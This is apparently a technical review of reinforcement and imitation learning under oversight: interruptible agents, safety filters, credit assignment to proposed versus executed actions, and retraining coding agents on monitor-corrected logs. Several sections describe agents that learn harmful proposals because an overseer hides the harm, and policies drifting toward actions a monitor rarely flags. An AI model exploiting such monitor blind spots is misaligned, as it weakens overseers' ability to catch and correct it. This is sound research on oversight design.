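The results on Q-learning and Sarsa generalise earlier work on people interrupting robots. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and carries it in, so a trip earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers valued the outdoor work more and never meant the interruptions to be part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce a bias too.

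They propose to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. The executed actions then follow a mixture:

μ(a | s) = θ I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) · π(a | s)

I(s) is the chance that an interruption is called for in state s, θ limits how often the interruption happens, and π_INT is the policy the agent follows when interrupted, such as stopping. An algorithm is safely interruptible if, after learning from interrupted runs, π eventually acts as well as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. The policy to be learned is therefore the best one for an agent acting alone, even when the interruptions continue.

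Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa does not. Their counterexample uses a discount factor of 0.5 and two kinds of work. The first gives a reward of 0.9 per step and never leads to an interruption, so its total value is 1.8. The second gives 1 per step and would be worth 2 without interruptions, but it leads to a state in which an interruption forces the agent to take a step with no reward. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the second kind is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns from the actions that took effect, so it learns to choose the first kind, which is worth 0.2 less in a world without interruptions. Virtual Sarsa corrects this by using a next action drawn from π in the update.

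In their framework, the decision to interrupt depends on the situation, whereas a monitor for a coding agent reacts to the command the agent proposes. Langlois and Everitt's proofs also cover interruptions that depend on the proposed action. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the question to several agents that learn together.

The guarantees hold only in the limit and only with enough exploration. If the overseer always interrupts the agent in some situation, the agent may never learn what its own choices would have led to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ below one during learning and let it approach one slowly. In one of their schedules, the gap between θ and one shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. They also extended the result from small tables to an idealised learner for any computable,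 deterministic environment. They left open whether methods that search directly for a policy, including policy gradients, can easily be made safely interruptible.

### When training through a filter costs nothing

Safe interruptibility is the wrong goal for a developer whose overseer will remain after training. The developer may worry that constant correction during training leaves the agent with a worse policy than it could have learned. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that correction by a safety filter need not have this effect if the filter is ideal and the same filter stays in place at deployment.

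The theorem defines safety in terms of failure states, which the system must never enter. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to a state from which the system can still avoid failure forever. A filter φ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It is perfect if every action it returns is safe and it returns every safe proposal unchanged.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes a, the environment responds to φ(s, a), and the learning algorithm credits the result to a. The optimal value V of a state satisfies:

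V(s) = max { R(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The maximum is over all proposals a, safe or not, and s′ is the state that follows the executed action. φ(s, a) is always a safe action by the first condition, and the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it, by the second. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over safe actions, and the equation becomes the one for the best policy that is always safe. With discounting, the equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal. An algorithm that gets within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment also gets within ε of the best safe policy, as long as its actions still pass through the filter.

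This agrees with Orseau and Armstrong's result, because the two theorems assume different ways of assigning credit, and both can apply to the same algorithm. Q-learning learns the best policy for a world without the overseer if it credits results to executed actions, and the best policy for a world with the overseer if it credits them to proposed actions. In the coding example, a deletion is worth −5 in the first case and 0.6525 in the second.

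Besides a perfect filter, the proof assumes that every training run starts in a state from which failure is avoidable, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It also assumes that the learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems and explores enough in the filtered one. The comparison is with the best policy that never risks failure, which may earn less reward than a policy that does.

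Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, reaching a goal among obstacles and driving fast around a circle inside a wall. One filter simulated the car up to 100 steps ahead and let a proposal through only if the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety and needed less computation, allowed some violations but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. With both filters, final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. The claim about performance requires that a filter stop unsafe actions and let every safe action through, but the zero violations show only that the simulating filter stopped unsafe actions.

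### Imperfect and temporary overseers

The overseer in the coding example meets neither condition for a perfect filter, because it lets 5% of deletions through and flags 5% of fixes.

The harm from the false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. With the trusted model as editor, an agent that always proposes a fix earns 0.9975 instead of 1, because the editor usually writes a fix too. If each false alarm ended the run, the same agent would complete twenty steps only 36% of the time. It would then have a reason to prefer actions that the overseer seldom flags, even if they were worse for the task.

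Missed deletions do harm, but they are also the only reason that training strongly discourages the agent from proposing deletions. As the overseer catches more deletions, the penalty for proposing one shrinks. If it caught every deletion and replaced each with a fix, proposing a deletion would be worth as much as proposing a fix.

Real oversight may also not be a fixed function of the state and the proposal. Developers update monitors, and human reviewers differ from one another and from day to day. Under resampling, the replacement comes from the agent's own policy, so the response to a flagged proposal changes as the agent learns. The proof by Oh and colleagues does not directly cover that case unless each new draw counts as a separate step.

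Robotics provides some evidence on approximate filters. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem for a neural-network filter and note that it gives no guarantee for their deployed controller, because the network only approximates a perfect filter. In simulation, their humanoid robot kept 97% of its unfiltered return while walking around a protected region, with a safety rate of 99.95%. The lost 3% may come from errors in the filter or from the restriction itself, since the unfiltered robot was free to enter the region.

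Changing the filter between training and deployment seems to matter more. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to reach the other's line, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots trained with a learned safety filter won 76.5% of their simulated games and avoided violations in 90%. Wu and colleagues also added the same filter, only at deployment, to robots trained without one by four other methods. Their safety rates rose by as much as 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points, and none exceeded 53.5%.

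In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training made three of the four methods worse. The best of them won 68.1% of games without the filter and 46.0% with it. The four methods also handled violations differently from the filtered training, so the filter alone may not explain why the robots that trained with it did better. The drop when the filter was added after training is clearer evidence of its effect, because the policies themselves did not change.

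Wu and colleagues tested a filter added after training. The theorem gives no assurance in the opposite case, where an overseer is removed after training. Under the earlier example's overseer, which turns every deletion into a fix, an agent that always proposes a fix and an agent that always proposes a deletion both earn 1, and both count as optimal under the theorem. Once the overseer is removed, the agent that proposes fixes still earns 1, but the one that proposes deletions earns −5. The training reward doesn't favor either policy unless the developer also rewards the agent for avoiding interventions.

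## Crediting the proposed action or the executed one

When an overseer edits a step, a policy gradient has to credit the return to either the proposed action or the executed one. If the developer will keep the overseer, crediting the proposed action gives the correct gradient, but neither choice gives the gradient for an agent acting alone.

### Why the proposed action gives an unbiased gradient

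Let b be the proposed action, a the executed action, and K(a | s, b) the probability that the overseer turns b into a in state s. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product that contains three factors for each step:

π(b | s) · K(a | s, b) · p(s′ | s, a)

These are the agent's choice, the overseer's response and the environment's response. Training adjusts only the first. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the overseer's and environment's terms drop out of the derivative because they don't depend on the agent's parameters. The gradient of the expected return J is therefore:

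∇J = E[ Σ G · ∇log π(b | s) ]

The sum is over the steps of the run, G is the return from that step onward, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the agent's parameters. This is the ordinary policy gradient, computed with the proposed action. The average is over runs with the overseer in place, so the update raises the return that the agent and overseer earn together. K doesn't appear in the formula, so the developer doesn't need to know the flag probabilities or how the editor picks a replacement.

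The overseer's decision may depend on the state and on everything the agent sampled. If a monitor reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its command, the reasoning has to be treated as part of the action. If the system hands control to a person after three denials, the number of denials is part of the state, and the gradient stays unbiased even if the agent cannot see that number.

The derivation fails if K changes with π, which Langlois and Everitt's modified-action process allows. This happens, for example, when the overseer inspects the agent's weights, or when it resamples, because the replacement action then comes from the agent. With resampling, the remedy is to treat every draw as a separate action and credit the return to all of them, including the rejected ones. A monitor that developers retune between training rounds is less of a problem. Each round's gradient is correct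 for the monitor used in that round, although the policy has to keep adapting as the monitor changes.

### The bias from executed actions

For the coding agent, suppose the policy gives each of the three actions a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. The expected gradient on the logit of action x is then:

π(x) · (Q(x) − J)

Q(x) is the expected return after proposing x. Without an overseer, proposing a deletion has an expected return of −5 and the average is 0.25, so the gradient on the deletion logit is 0.1 × (−5.25) = −0.525. When the overseer edits actions, proposing a deletion has an expected return of 0.6525 and the average is 0.88, so the gradient shrinks to −0.023, about a twenty-third as large.

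A training program that takes the log at face value would instead treat the executed actions as the agent's own samples. Most policy-gradient methods also subtract a baseline v from the return, usually an estimate of the average, to reduce noise. The expected gradient on x becomes:

μ(x) · (r(x) − v) − π(x) · (J − v)

Here r(x) is the reward when x takes effect. If μ equals π, the terms containing v cancel, so the baseline does not affect the average update. When an overseer makes μ differ from π, those terms leave a remainder of v · (π(x) − μ(x)), and the average update depends on the baseline even though it should not.

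| Expected gradient on each logit | Fix (A) | Skip (B) | Delete (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.450 | 0.075 | −0.525 |
| Editing, proposed actions | 0.070 | −0.047 | −0.023 |
| Editing, executed actions, no baseline | 0.289 | −0.176 | −0.113 |
| Editing, executed actions, baseline 0.88 | 0.097 | −0.068 | −0.029 |
| Editing, executed actions, every reward lowered by 2, no baseline | −0.146 | 0.069 | 0.077 |

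In the last row, every reward is lowered by the same amount, which doesn't change which action is best. But because all the rewards are now negative, the update makes each logged action less likely, and it pushes hardest against fixes because the editor has made them common in the log. Training would then move the agent away from fixing the code and toward skipping and deleting.

With an accurate baseline, the gradient from executed actions points in nearly the same direction here as the gradient from proposals, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the overseer caught every deletion, replaced each with a fix and let everything else through. The gradient from proposals on the deletion's logit would be +0.015, because proposing a deletion would get a reward of 1 when the average is 0.85. The gradient from executed actions, with the same average as the baseline, would be zero. The positive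 value is correct for a system that keeps this overseer, and it trains the agent to propose more deletions.

The bias comes from how often an action appears. When a policy gradient reinforces an action that had a probability of one in 10,000, it raises that action's logit almost as far as a single update can. This rarely matters in ordinary training, because the agent takes the action only once in 10,000 steps, but an overseer can insert it at every flagged step.

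Under resampling, however, the executed actions alone give the correct gradient for the overseen system if all draws come from the same state and the baseline equals the true average for that state. This works because the rejected draws' contribution then averages to zero. In the example, the correct gradient on the deletion under resampling is −0.040, but using the executed actions alone without the baseline gives −0.120.

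An accurate baseline is harder to get on long runs. Some methods for training language models use one number for a whole run, such as the average return of several attempts at the same task. If the expected return from a step is higher than that number, the update makes whatever the overseer added to the log more likely, whether or not it helped, and if the expected return is lower, the update makes it less likely.

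Even the correct gradient is harder to estimate when an overseer hides the harm. When the agent acts alone, about seven sampled steps are enough to bring the standard error of the estimated deletion gradient down to the size of the gradient. When the overseer edits its actions, this takes about 270 steps, because almost all the information comes from the one step in 200 where a deletion is executed.

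### The same result in safe reinforcement learning

Research on safety filters reached the same conclusion. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to describe a filter that projects unsafe actions onto safe ones. The filter can be part of the environment, so that an unsafe policy acts in a protected world, or part of the policy, so that a safe policy acts in the real one. For the second description, they cite a result by Sébastien Gros and colleagues that the gradient is unbiased if the value estimate refers to the executed action and the log-probability to the proposed one. This avoids computing the probability of the executed action, which the second description seems to require but which has no simple formula under projection.

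The two descriptions are the same in practice for one common group of algorithms, which judge an action by the rewards that followed and by the estimated values of the states before and after it. The estimate doesn't use the action itself, so it doesn't matter which action the program names. Markgraf and colleagues proved that, from the same starting point, every update is identical under both descriptions. The proof covers algorithms that follow the policy gradient directly, but not proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

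Work with PPO nevertheless follows the same rule. For their humanoid robot, Zhang and colleagues calculate PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities from the proposed actions and take the returns from the filtered runs. They hold the filter fixed during each policy update. In some runs a separate backup controller takes over for a time, and they use those runs to train the filter and its safety estimates, but not the policy.

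### Four ways to record a corrected step

Krasowski and colleagues tested this choice directly. They distinguished four learning tuples, which are the combinations of state, action, next state and reward that a program can store after a correction.

| Tuple | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | As received |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | As received, minus a penalty for the correction |
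| Safe action | Executed | As received |
| Both | One entry for each action | Penalty on the entry for the proposed action |

In the main test, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) moved in a vertical plane and had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The experiments used five reinforcement learning algorithms, two of them versions of PPO, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. Some runs used random replacement and others projection.

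The adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both kinds of correction, and a constant penalty was enough. Storing the executed action, alone or with the proposed one, helped under projection but hurt under replacement.

Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how far the correction moves the action. Projection makes the smallest safe change, so the executed action is often one the policy might have chosen, while a random replacement usually isn't. The harm was clearest with PPO, which assumes that its data came from the current policy. They recommend storing executed actions only for off-policy algorithms.

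This fits the mathematics, because the executed-action gradient is biased in proportion to the gap between μ and π. But that bias doesn't explain why executed actions did better than plain proposals under projection, where proposals should also have given an unbiased gradient. One reason is that the averages mix PPO with algorithms that learn a value for each action, and using proposals causes a different problem in those algorithms.

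### When a filter hides the difference between actions

Many algorithms for robots train two networks together, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the value of each action in each state. Training shifts the output of the actor, which is the policy, in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so that estimate must vary with the action.

A projection filter can remove the slope in a critic's values that would lead the actor back toward the safe set. The filter maps different unsafe proposals to the same safe action, which is called action aliasing, so a critic trained on proposals learns that they are equally good. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. They trained a critic for one fixed state of a quadrotor and let a policy follow it for 50 steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With a filter, the policy never entered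 the safe set, and even after projection its final action was not the best safe action.

Making the filter part of the actor moves the problem from the critic to the actor's update. The critic now evaluates only safe actions, but the update depends on how the executed action changes with the proposed one, and that change is zero in the direction the projection removes. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, this did more damage than the flat critic, whose errors sometimes happen to produce a useful slope.

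*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hard switch to a fallback controller removes the signal completely, because the executed action no longer depends on the proposed one. Its method instead executes a weighted average of the proposed action and a safe one, with more weight on the safe action as the risk grows. The proposal keeps some influence until the safe action has all the weight. This works for motor commands, where a point between two valid actions is also valid, but there is no such midpoint between deleting a database and editing a file.

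*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) uses a neural network as the editor. One policy proposes actions for the task, and the editor adjusts them for safety. The critic learns from executed actions, and the proposing policy learns from the gradient of the critic's estimate, backpropagated through the editor. Yu and colleagues note that the editor changes the proposing policy's decision problem. A policy already trained to do the task well therefore has to keep learning as the editor changes.

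Some programs train the critic on executed actions but use it to rate proposed ones, even though it has no training data on the proposals that the filter changed. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this design with one that trains the critic on proposals, using the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Both versions penalized interventions. One of ten runs stalled with the inconsistent critic and none with the critic trained on proposals, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in PPO between the actions used to compute the gradient and the actions executed. It adds a loss that pulls proposals toward their filtered versions, so that the two differ less often.

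### Removing the filter after training

All of these methods can produce a policy that works well only with its filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence by using PPO to train a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. The filter used a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from danger, and changed any movement that would reduce this margin too quickly. They trained policies with the filter, with a penalty for proposals that the filter would change, with both, and with neither, then tested them in 1,000 random environments.

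| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter was nearly perfect while the filter remained, but once it was removed, the policy did worse than one that had never had a filter. This is expected from the gradient when an overseer turns harmful proposals into harmless results. The unfiltered policy, by contrast, had collided during training and lost reward for it.

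Most of the improvement came from the penalty, since adding the filter raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement, success was 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the penalty alone, a larger gap of 4.1 points. The 1,000 tests measure how reliable each trained policy was, but not how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

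The combination has since been applied to harder problems. *HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a humanoid robot to keep its balance while carrying loads, with no filter at deployment. In simulation, it reduced the paper's combined measure of balance error by 35.7% compared with the same training without the barrier function.

The penalty from *CBF-RL* worked much less well for a team of robots. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, had three simulated robots cross an arena with four obstacles. They trained a policy with a filter and soft actor-critic (SAC), a method whose critic rates the actor's proposals. When tested without the filter, every robot still reached its goal, but 98.3% of test runs included a collision. Adding the penalty reduced that to 44.0%, but only 11.4% of the robots reached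 their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages approaching any obstacle or robot, and in a crowded crossing every route comes close to one.

They did better by learning from the executed actions. Their method, implicit Q-learning, estimates values only for actions that took effect. It then trains the policy to imitate those actions, giving more weight to the ones that turned out well and the ones where the filter had stepped in. Without the filter, collisions occurred in 8.0% of runs. Crediting the executed action biases a policy gradient, which treats the logged actions as samples from π, but it can work, as it did here, in an off-policy value method, which doesn't need them to be.

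Even with correct credit, the training data contained few examples of how to escape a near-collision, because the filter had prevented near-collisions. When Gadipudi and colleagues put 16 robots in the arena, policies from both SAC and implicit Q-learning collided in every run. They then generated artificial near-collisions, ran the filter on each one, and trained the policy to copy the filter's actions. This eliminated collisions in runs with three robots, whichever learning method they combined it with, and reduced them to between 2% and 13% of runs with 16.

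Their three robots had a precise filter that the developers could query in any situation. Developers of a coding agent could similarly construct risky states, such as a session with production credentials left in view, and ask the overseer for its correction without running anything. This is practical with a model as overseer but much more expensive with a person.

### What carries over to language-model agents

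The argument for crediting proposals applies unchanged to language models, because it requires no formula for the overseer, no distance between actions and no smooth path from the proposal to the correction. Language models also mostly avoid the problem with actors that follow a critic's slope, since the usual training methods reinforce sampled text according to its return and never differentiate through the action. However, proposals that lead to the same correction still earn the same return, so training cannot distinguish a slightly excessive deletion from a disastrous one if the overseer always catches both.

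The experimental results are less certain to apply to coding agents. The experiments use motor commands with a few dimensions, filters that apply a fixed rule, and rewards at nearly every step, whereas a coding agent may write hundreds of tokens in one action and receive a single score at the end. The results on learning tuples suggest that crediting executed actions does less harm when an edit stays close to what the agent might have written. For text, closeness means probability under the agent's policy, which the number of changed characters predicts poorly. Replacing one file name in a command can produce something the agent would almost never write, while a command written entirely by a similar model may be quite likely. Developers can measure closeness by computing the edited text's probability under the agent's own model.

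Storage also makes it harder to credit a proposal that an edit has removed from the log, because the training program needs the discarded text, the exact context in which the agent wrote it, and the return of the run that continued from the correction. The proposal then forms a short side branch that ends where the overseer stepped in. Claude Code avoids this branch by keeping both the proposal and the denial in the history.

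A simpler option is to leave the edited tokens out of the loss. Agent training programs already do this with command output, which the model reads as context but the update doesn't make more or less likely. Treating the overseer's text the same way avoids crediting the agent with actions it didn't choose. The agent still chose its later actions, given the history it saw, so they can be trained on as usual.

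If the program omits the edited tokens and credits the proposed ones, the result is the unbiased gradient for the overseen system. If it omits both, each flagged step contributes nothing. In the coding example with the 0.88 baseline, the gradients then become 0.079 for fixing, −0.052 for skipping and −0.028 for deleting. These are close to the correct values of 0.070, −0.047 and −0.023, but only because the editor's average reward of 0.95 is close to the baseline. Giving a flagged proposal no update amounts to assuming that its reward equals the baseline, so the gradients would match if the baseline were exactly 0.95. With no baseline, the gradient for deleting would be −0.087 instead of −0.023.

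The assumption is more dangerous on hard tasks. If the agent's ordinary attempts mostly earn less than the baseline, training makes them less likely and applies no update to flagged proposals, which therefore become relatively more likely. Cursor's model learned to make invalid tool calls for the same reason.

Leaving out the edited tokens doesn't solve the main problem for an agent that will later work without its overseer. The gradient on deletion is −0.028 when the program omits every flagged step, −0.023 when it credits the proposals, and −0.525 when the agent acts alone. The first two gradients are much weaker because they don't include the harm that the overseer prevented. The developer has to account for that harm, either by penalizing proposals that the overseer flags or by giving more weight to the few deletions that got through.

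## Fine-tuning by imitating corrected logs

Supervised fine-tuning has no return to credit, so it avoids the choice between proposed and executed actions that a policy gradient faces. For a log of executed actions in a single state, supervised fine-tuning minimises:

−Σ μ(a) log π(a)

The imitation loss is lowest when π = μ, and each update changes the logit of action x in proportion to μ(x) − π(x), regardless of rewards. When a trusted model edits the coding agent's flagged actions without regard to what the agent proposed, μ(x) − π(x) is +0.2175 for fixing the code, −0.1225 for skipping the test and −0.095 for deleting the database.

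If training makes the agent match μ exactly, the agent alone will do what the agent and editor used to do together, and its average reward without an overseer will rise from 0.25 to 0.88. The 0.88 figure was far too high as an estimate of the original agent's performance, but it is accurate for the retrained agent. Robots that learned by reinforcement while a filter corrected their actions often failed once the filter was removed, whereas imitation trains the agent to take the corrected actions itself.

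Most of the gain comes from removing the steps the overseer rejected. Training only on the steps that passed gives the same distribution as resampling, which has a value of 0.86, so the editor's own text adds less than 0.03.

Imitating μ is therefore the right choice for a developer who wants the agent to behave as corrected, but not for one who wants to preserve the agent's original behaviour, for instance to keep measuring it. Imitation also reproduces the bad actions the overseer missed, so the retrained agent still deletes the database in 0.5% of steps.

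### When the editor is weaker than the agent

A developer may trust a model because it is small and well understood, but that model may be a worse programmer than the agent it corrects. Suppose a better agent fixes the code 98% of the time and skips the test otherwise. The overseer still flags 5% of fixes and 50% of skips, but the editor now skips the test half the time when it replaces a flagged action. Although the overseer is ten times as likely to flag a skip as a fix, 83% of its flags fall on fixes because the agent proposes far more of them. Half of the flagged fixes become skips, so skips make up 4% of the log, twice the agent's own rate.

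If the developer trains on this log, deploys the new agent under the same overseer and editor, and repeats the process, the share of skips reaches 7.7% after five rounds and settles at 9.1%. In general, the policy settles where the overseer removes each action as fast as the editor puts it back, π(a)q(a) = F·e(a), which gives:

π(a) ∝ e(a) / q(a)

The original agent does not appear in this formula, so its abilities survive only to the extent that the editor shares them. If the overseer flagged every action at the same rate, the loop would end with an exact copy of the editor.

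The loop can also produce an agent better than its editor when the flags are informative. The earlier editor alone fixes the code 90% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.95. The agent trained with that editor ends up fixing the code 98.9% of the time and earning an average reward of 0.99.

### Repeated filtering favours what is seldom flagged

Resampling avoids the weak editor, because every action in the log is the agent's own. But if the developer repeatedly resamples and imitates, the filter acts again in each round. After n rounds the policy is:

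πₙ(a) ∝ π(a)(1 − q(a))ⁿ

In the coding example, five rounds of fine-tuning raise the share of fixes from 60% to 98%, because the overseer flags the two worse actions much more often than fixes. However, the formula contains no reward, so the process favours useful actions only if the overseer flags them less often than other actions.

Suppose the agent has two sound ways to repair a fault. It usually edits a configuration file, which the overseer wrongly flags 5% of the time, and occasionally adds a workaround elsewhere, which the overseer wrongly flags 1% of the time. Each round of fine-tuning multiplies the odds that the agent chooses the workaround by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. After 50 rounds, those odds have grown almost eightfold. If the agent initially edited the configuration file 90% of the time, it does so 53% of the time after 50 rounds and 13% after 100. The first round lowers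 that rate by only 0.4 percentage points, so someone comparing successive versions could easily miss the trend.

Fifty rounds need not take long. Cursor releases a version from its production training about every five hours, so it would complete fifty rounds in under eleven days. That training uses reinforcement learning, so it follows a different formula.

The developer can offset the drift by also discarding runs that fail their tests, because each round then multiplies an action's share by its success rate as well. The configuration edit would not lose share to the workaround if it succeeded at least 4.2% more often, in relative terms. Without this filter, or if both repairs pass the tests equally often, small differences in false alarms eventually determine which one the agent uses. The same selection favours harmful actions that the overseer rarely notices.

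### Who chooses the states and who labels them

On a long run, the model also has to handle states that are missing from the log. A perfect copy of μ would visit the logged states at the logged rates, as long as the overseer's decisions depended only on what the agent could see. A real copy makes mistakes, which can take it to other states. Suppose it has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, and that after one mistake every later step is also bad. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is about εt, so a run of T steps contains about εT²/2 bad steps on average. If ε is 0.1% and T is 100, that is five bad steps, compared with 0.1 if the agent recovered at once.

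Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to counter this compounding. The learner acts, so that the data include the states its own mistakes lead to, and an expert labels each state with the action it would have taken there. The learner trains on all the labels collected so far, then acts again. Under the theory's assumptions, the worst-case error grows in proportion to T rather than T².

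An overseen log resembles DAgger's data in that the agent's own actions produce most of the states. But the log contains a correction only where the overseer flagged something, while DAgger needs an answer at every state, which is a lot of work for people. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second robot task with 20 actions per second would need 600 labels per run. HG-DAgger, a variant by Kelly and colleagues, lets a person watch and take control when needed, and trains only on the person's actions.

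Mandlekar and colleagues' own method, intervention-weighted regression, draws half of each training batch from the interventions and half from the robot's own steps.

| Method | Who acts during collection | Whose actions the model copies | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating executed actions | Agent, with the overseer changing some steps | Both | As frequent as in the log |
| DAgger | Learner, with some expert turns early on | Expert, in every state | Equal |
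| HG-DAgger | Learner until a person takes over | Person, during interventions | Equal, with none on the learner's steps |
| Intervention-weighted regression | Learner until a person takes over | Both | Half on interventions, half on the learner's steps |

If the coding agent faced only one choice, copying only the editor's replacements would look best, with an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for equal weighting and 0.88 for the log's proportions. On longer tasks, however, copying the agent's own steps as well helps keep the new policy close to the old one, so it still reaches the states where the corrections apply.

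Mandlekar and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to thread a rod through a ring. They started from 30 demonstrations and added three rounds of interventions. The first policy succeeded 58.0% of the time, HG-DAgger 75.3%, and equal weighting 87.3%. Keeping the robot's steps without rebalancing gave 74.7%, so both parts of the method mattered. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, HG-DAgger scored 69.6% and equal weighting 87.5%. These figures use the best saved version from each training run, which raises every method's score. Equal weighting also scored higher when both methods trained on HG-DAgger's data.

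Equal weighting would be extreme on a log with few interventions. At the Codex rate of seven denials in 10,000 actions, each correction would count about 1,400 times as much as an ordinary step, and the model might memorise a handful of edits. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) met a related problem in *TRANSIC*, where they moved policies from simulation to a real robot that assembled furniture, using human corrections from between 17 and 100 runs per task. Fine-tuning with HG-DAgger or intervention-weighted regression tended to erase what the robot had learned in simulation. They instead left the original policy unchanged and trained a second one to predict the difference between the robot's state before and after a correction, along with a gate that determined when to apply the prediction. In five tests with deliberately enlarged differences between simulation and reality, this method succeeded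 77% of the time on average, compared with 18% for intervention-weighted regression.

In newer systems, a program decides when to call for help, which makes them more like a monitored coding agent. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) hands control to an operator when the robot's planned movements no longer resemble successful examples. Tang and Zhi keep the operator's segments only from successful runs, store each as a separate trajectory so that no training example crosses a change of control, and give the new segments a fixed share of each batch. They report higher success after retraining, and less operator time, than when people decided when to step in.

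The opposite gap arises when training data are recorded without an overseer but one is present at deployment. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied robots that learn from demonstrations and then run behind a safety filter, which pushes them off the demonstrated paths. With the same number of demonstrations but more varied routes, the rate of safe success rose from 0% to as much as 90%. A corrected log already contains states that follow corrections, so it especially suits a system that will keep its overseer.

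### Corrections for language-model agents

Language models can serve as experts far more cheaply than people, but DAgger is still awkward to apply. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer) explains that a single corrected action does not produce a finished run that tests can check. Asking the expert at every step also means reprocessing the long history each time.

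Lauffer and colleagues let the student model start each coding task, then had an expert model take over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert received the history in its own format, with no indication that another model had written it, and continued until the run ended. The researchers kept only runs that passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's part.

The 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 runs by the expert alone raised this to 36.0%. Training on a smaller mixture of 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs raised it to 39.0%, and adding about 1,000 more expert runs brought it to 40.0%. The timing of the handover made little difference, with early, middle and late switches scoring 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, a spread of eight tasks.

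Imitating runs that passed the tests could still harm a model. Some students solved easy tasks despite reading the same files over and over. Such runs made up 3.6% of the larger model's data, and leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. An overseer that looks for dangerous commands would probably allow these loops, since reading a file is harmless.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) later described a version closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher's share of turns shrank as training went on. The teacher labeled every turn, including those in which the student acted. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters and the teacher had 30 billion. The comparison below uses 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

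| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating full teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixture (DAgger) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole run and the teacher scores how likely it would have been to write each token. The method in the fourth row resembles the handover used by Lauffer and colleagues, except that the teacher also labels the student's turns. The mixture beat this method by a modest margin, 13 tasks for one student and 12 for the other.

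Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's choices differed from the teacher's in states the student itself had reached. Under plain imitation of teacher runs, the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the mixture, the gap stayed near 0.10, which is consistent with the student learning to handle its own mistakes.

An overseen log lacks the teacher's labels at unflagged steps, but if the editor is a model, the developer can add them later. The log preserves the states, so the editor can read each one and write the action it would have taken, without executing it. The labels are only as good as the editor, so the problem of the weak programmer applies here too.

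*MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared four options for how much of a correction the student should copy, using a 2.5-billion-parameter model and the same 12,180 candidate episodes. The test measured tool use over several turns.

| Training data | Multi-turn accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 14.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 19.00% |
| Teacher's next turn only | 24.88% |
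| Teacher's continuation to the end | 30.75% |
| Continuations that passed a check | 16.50% |

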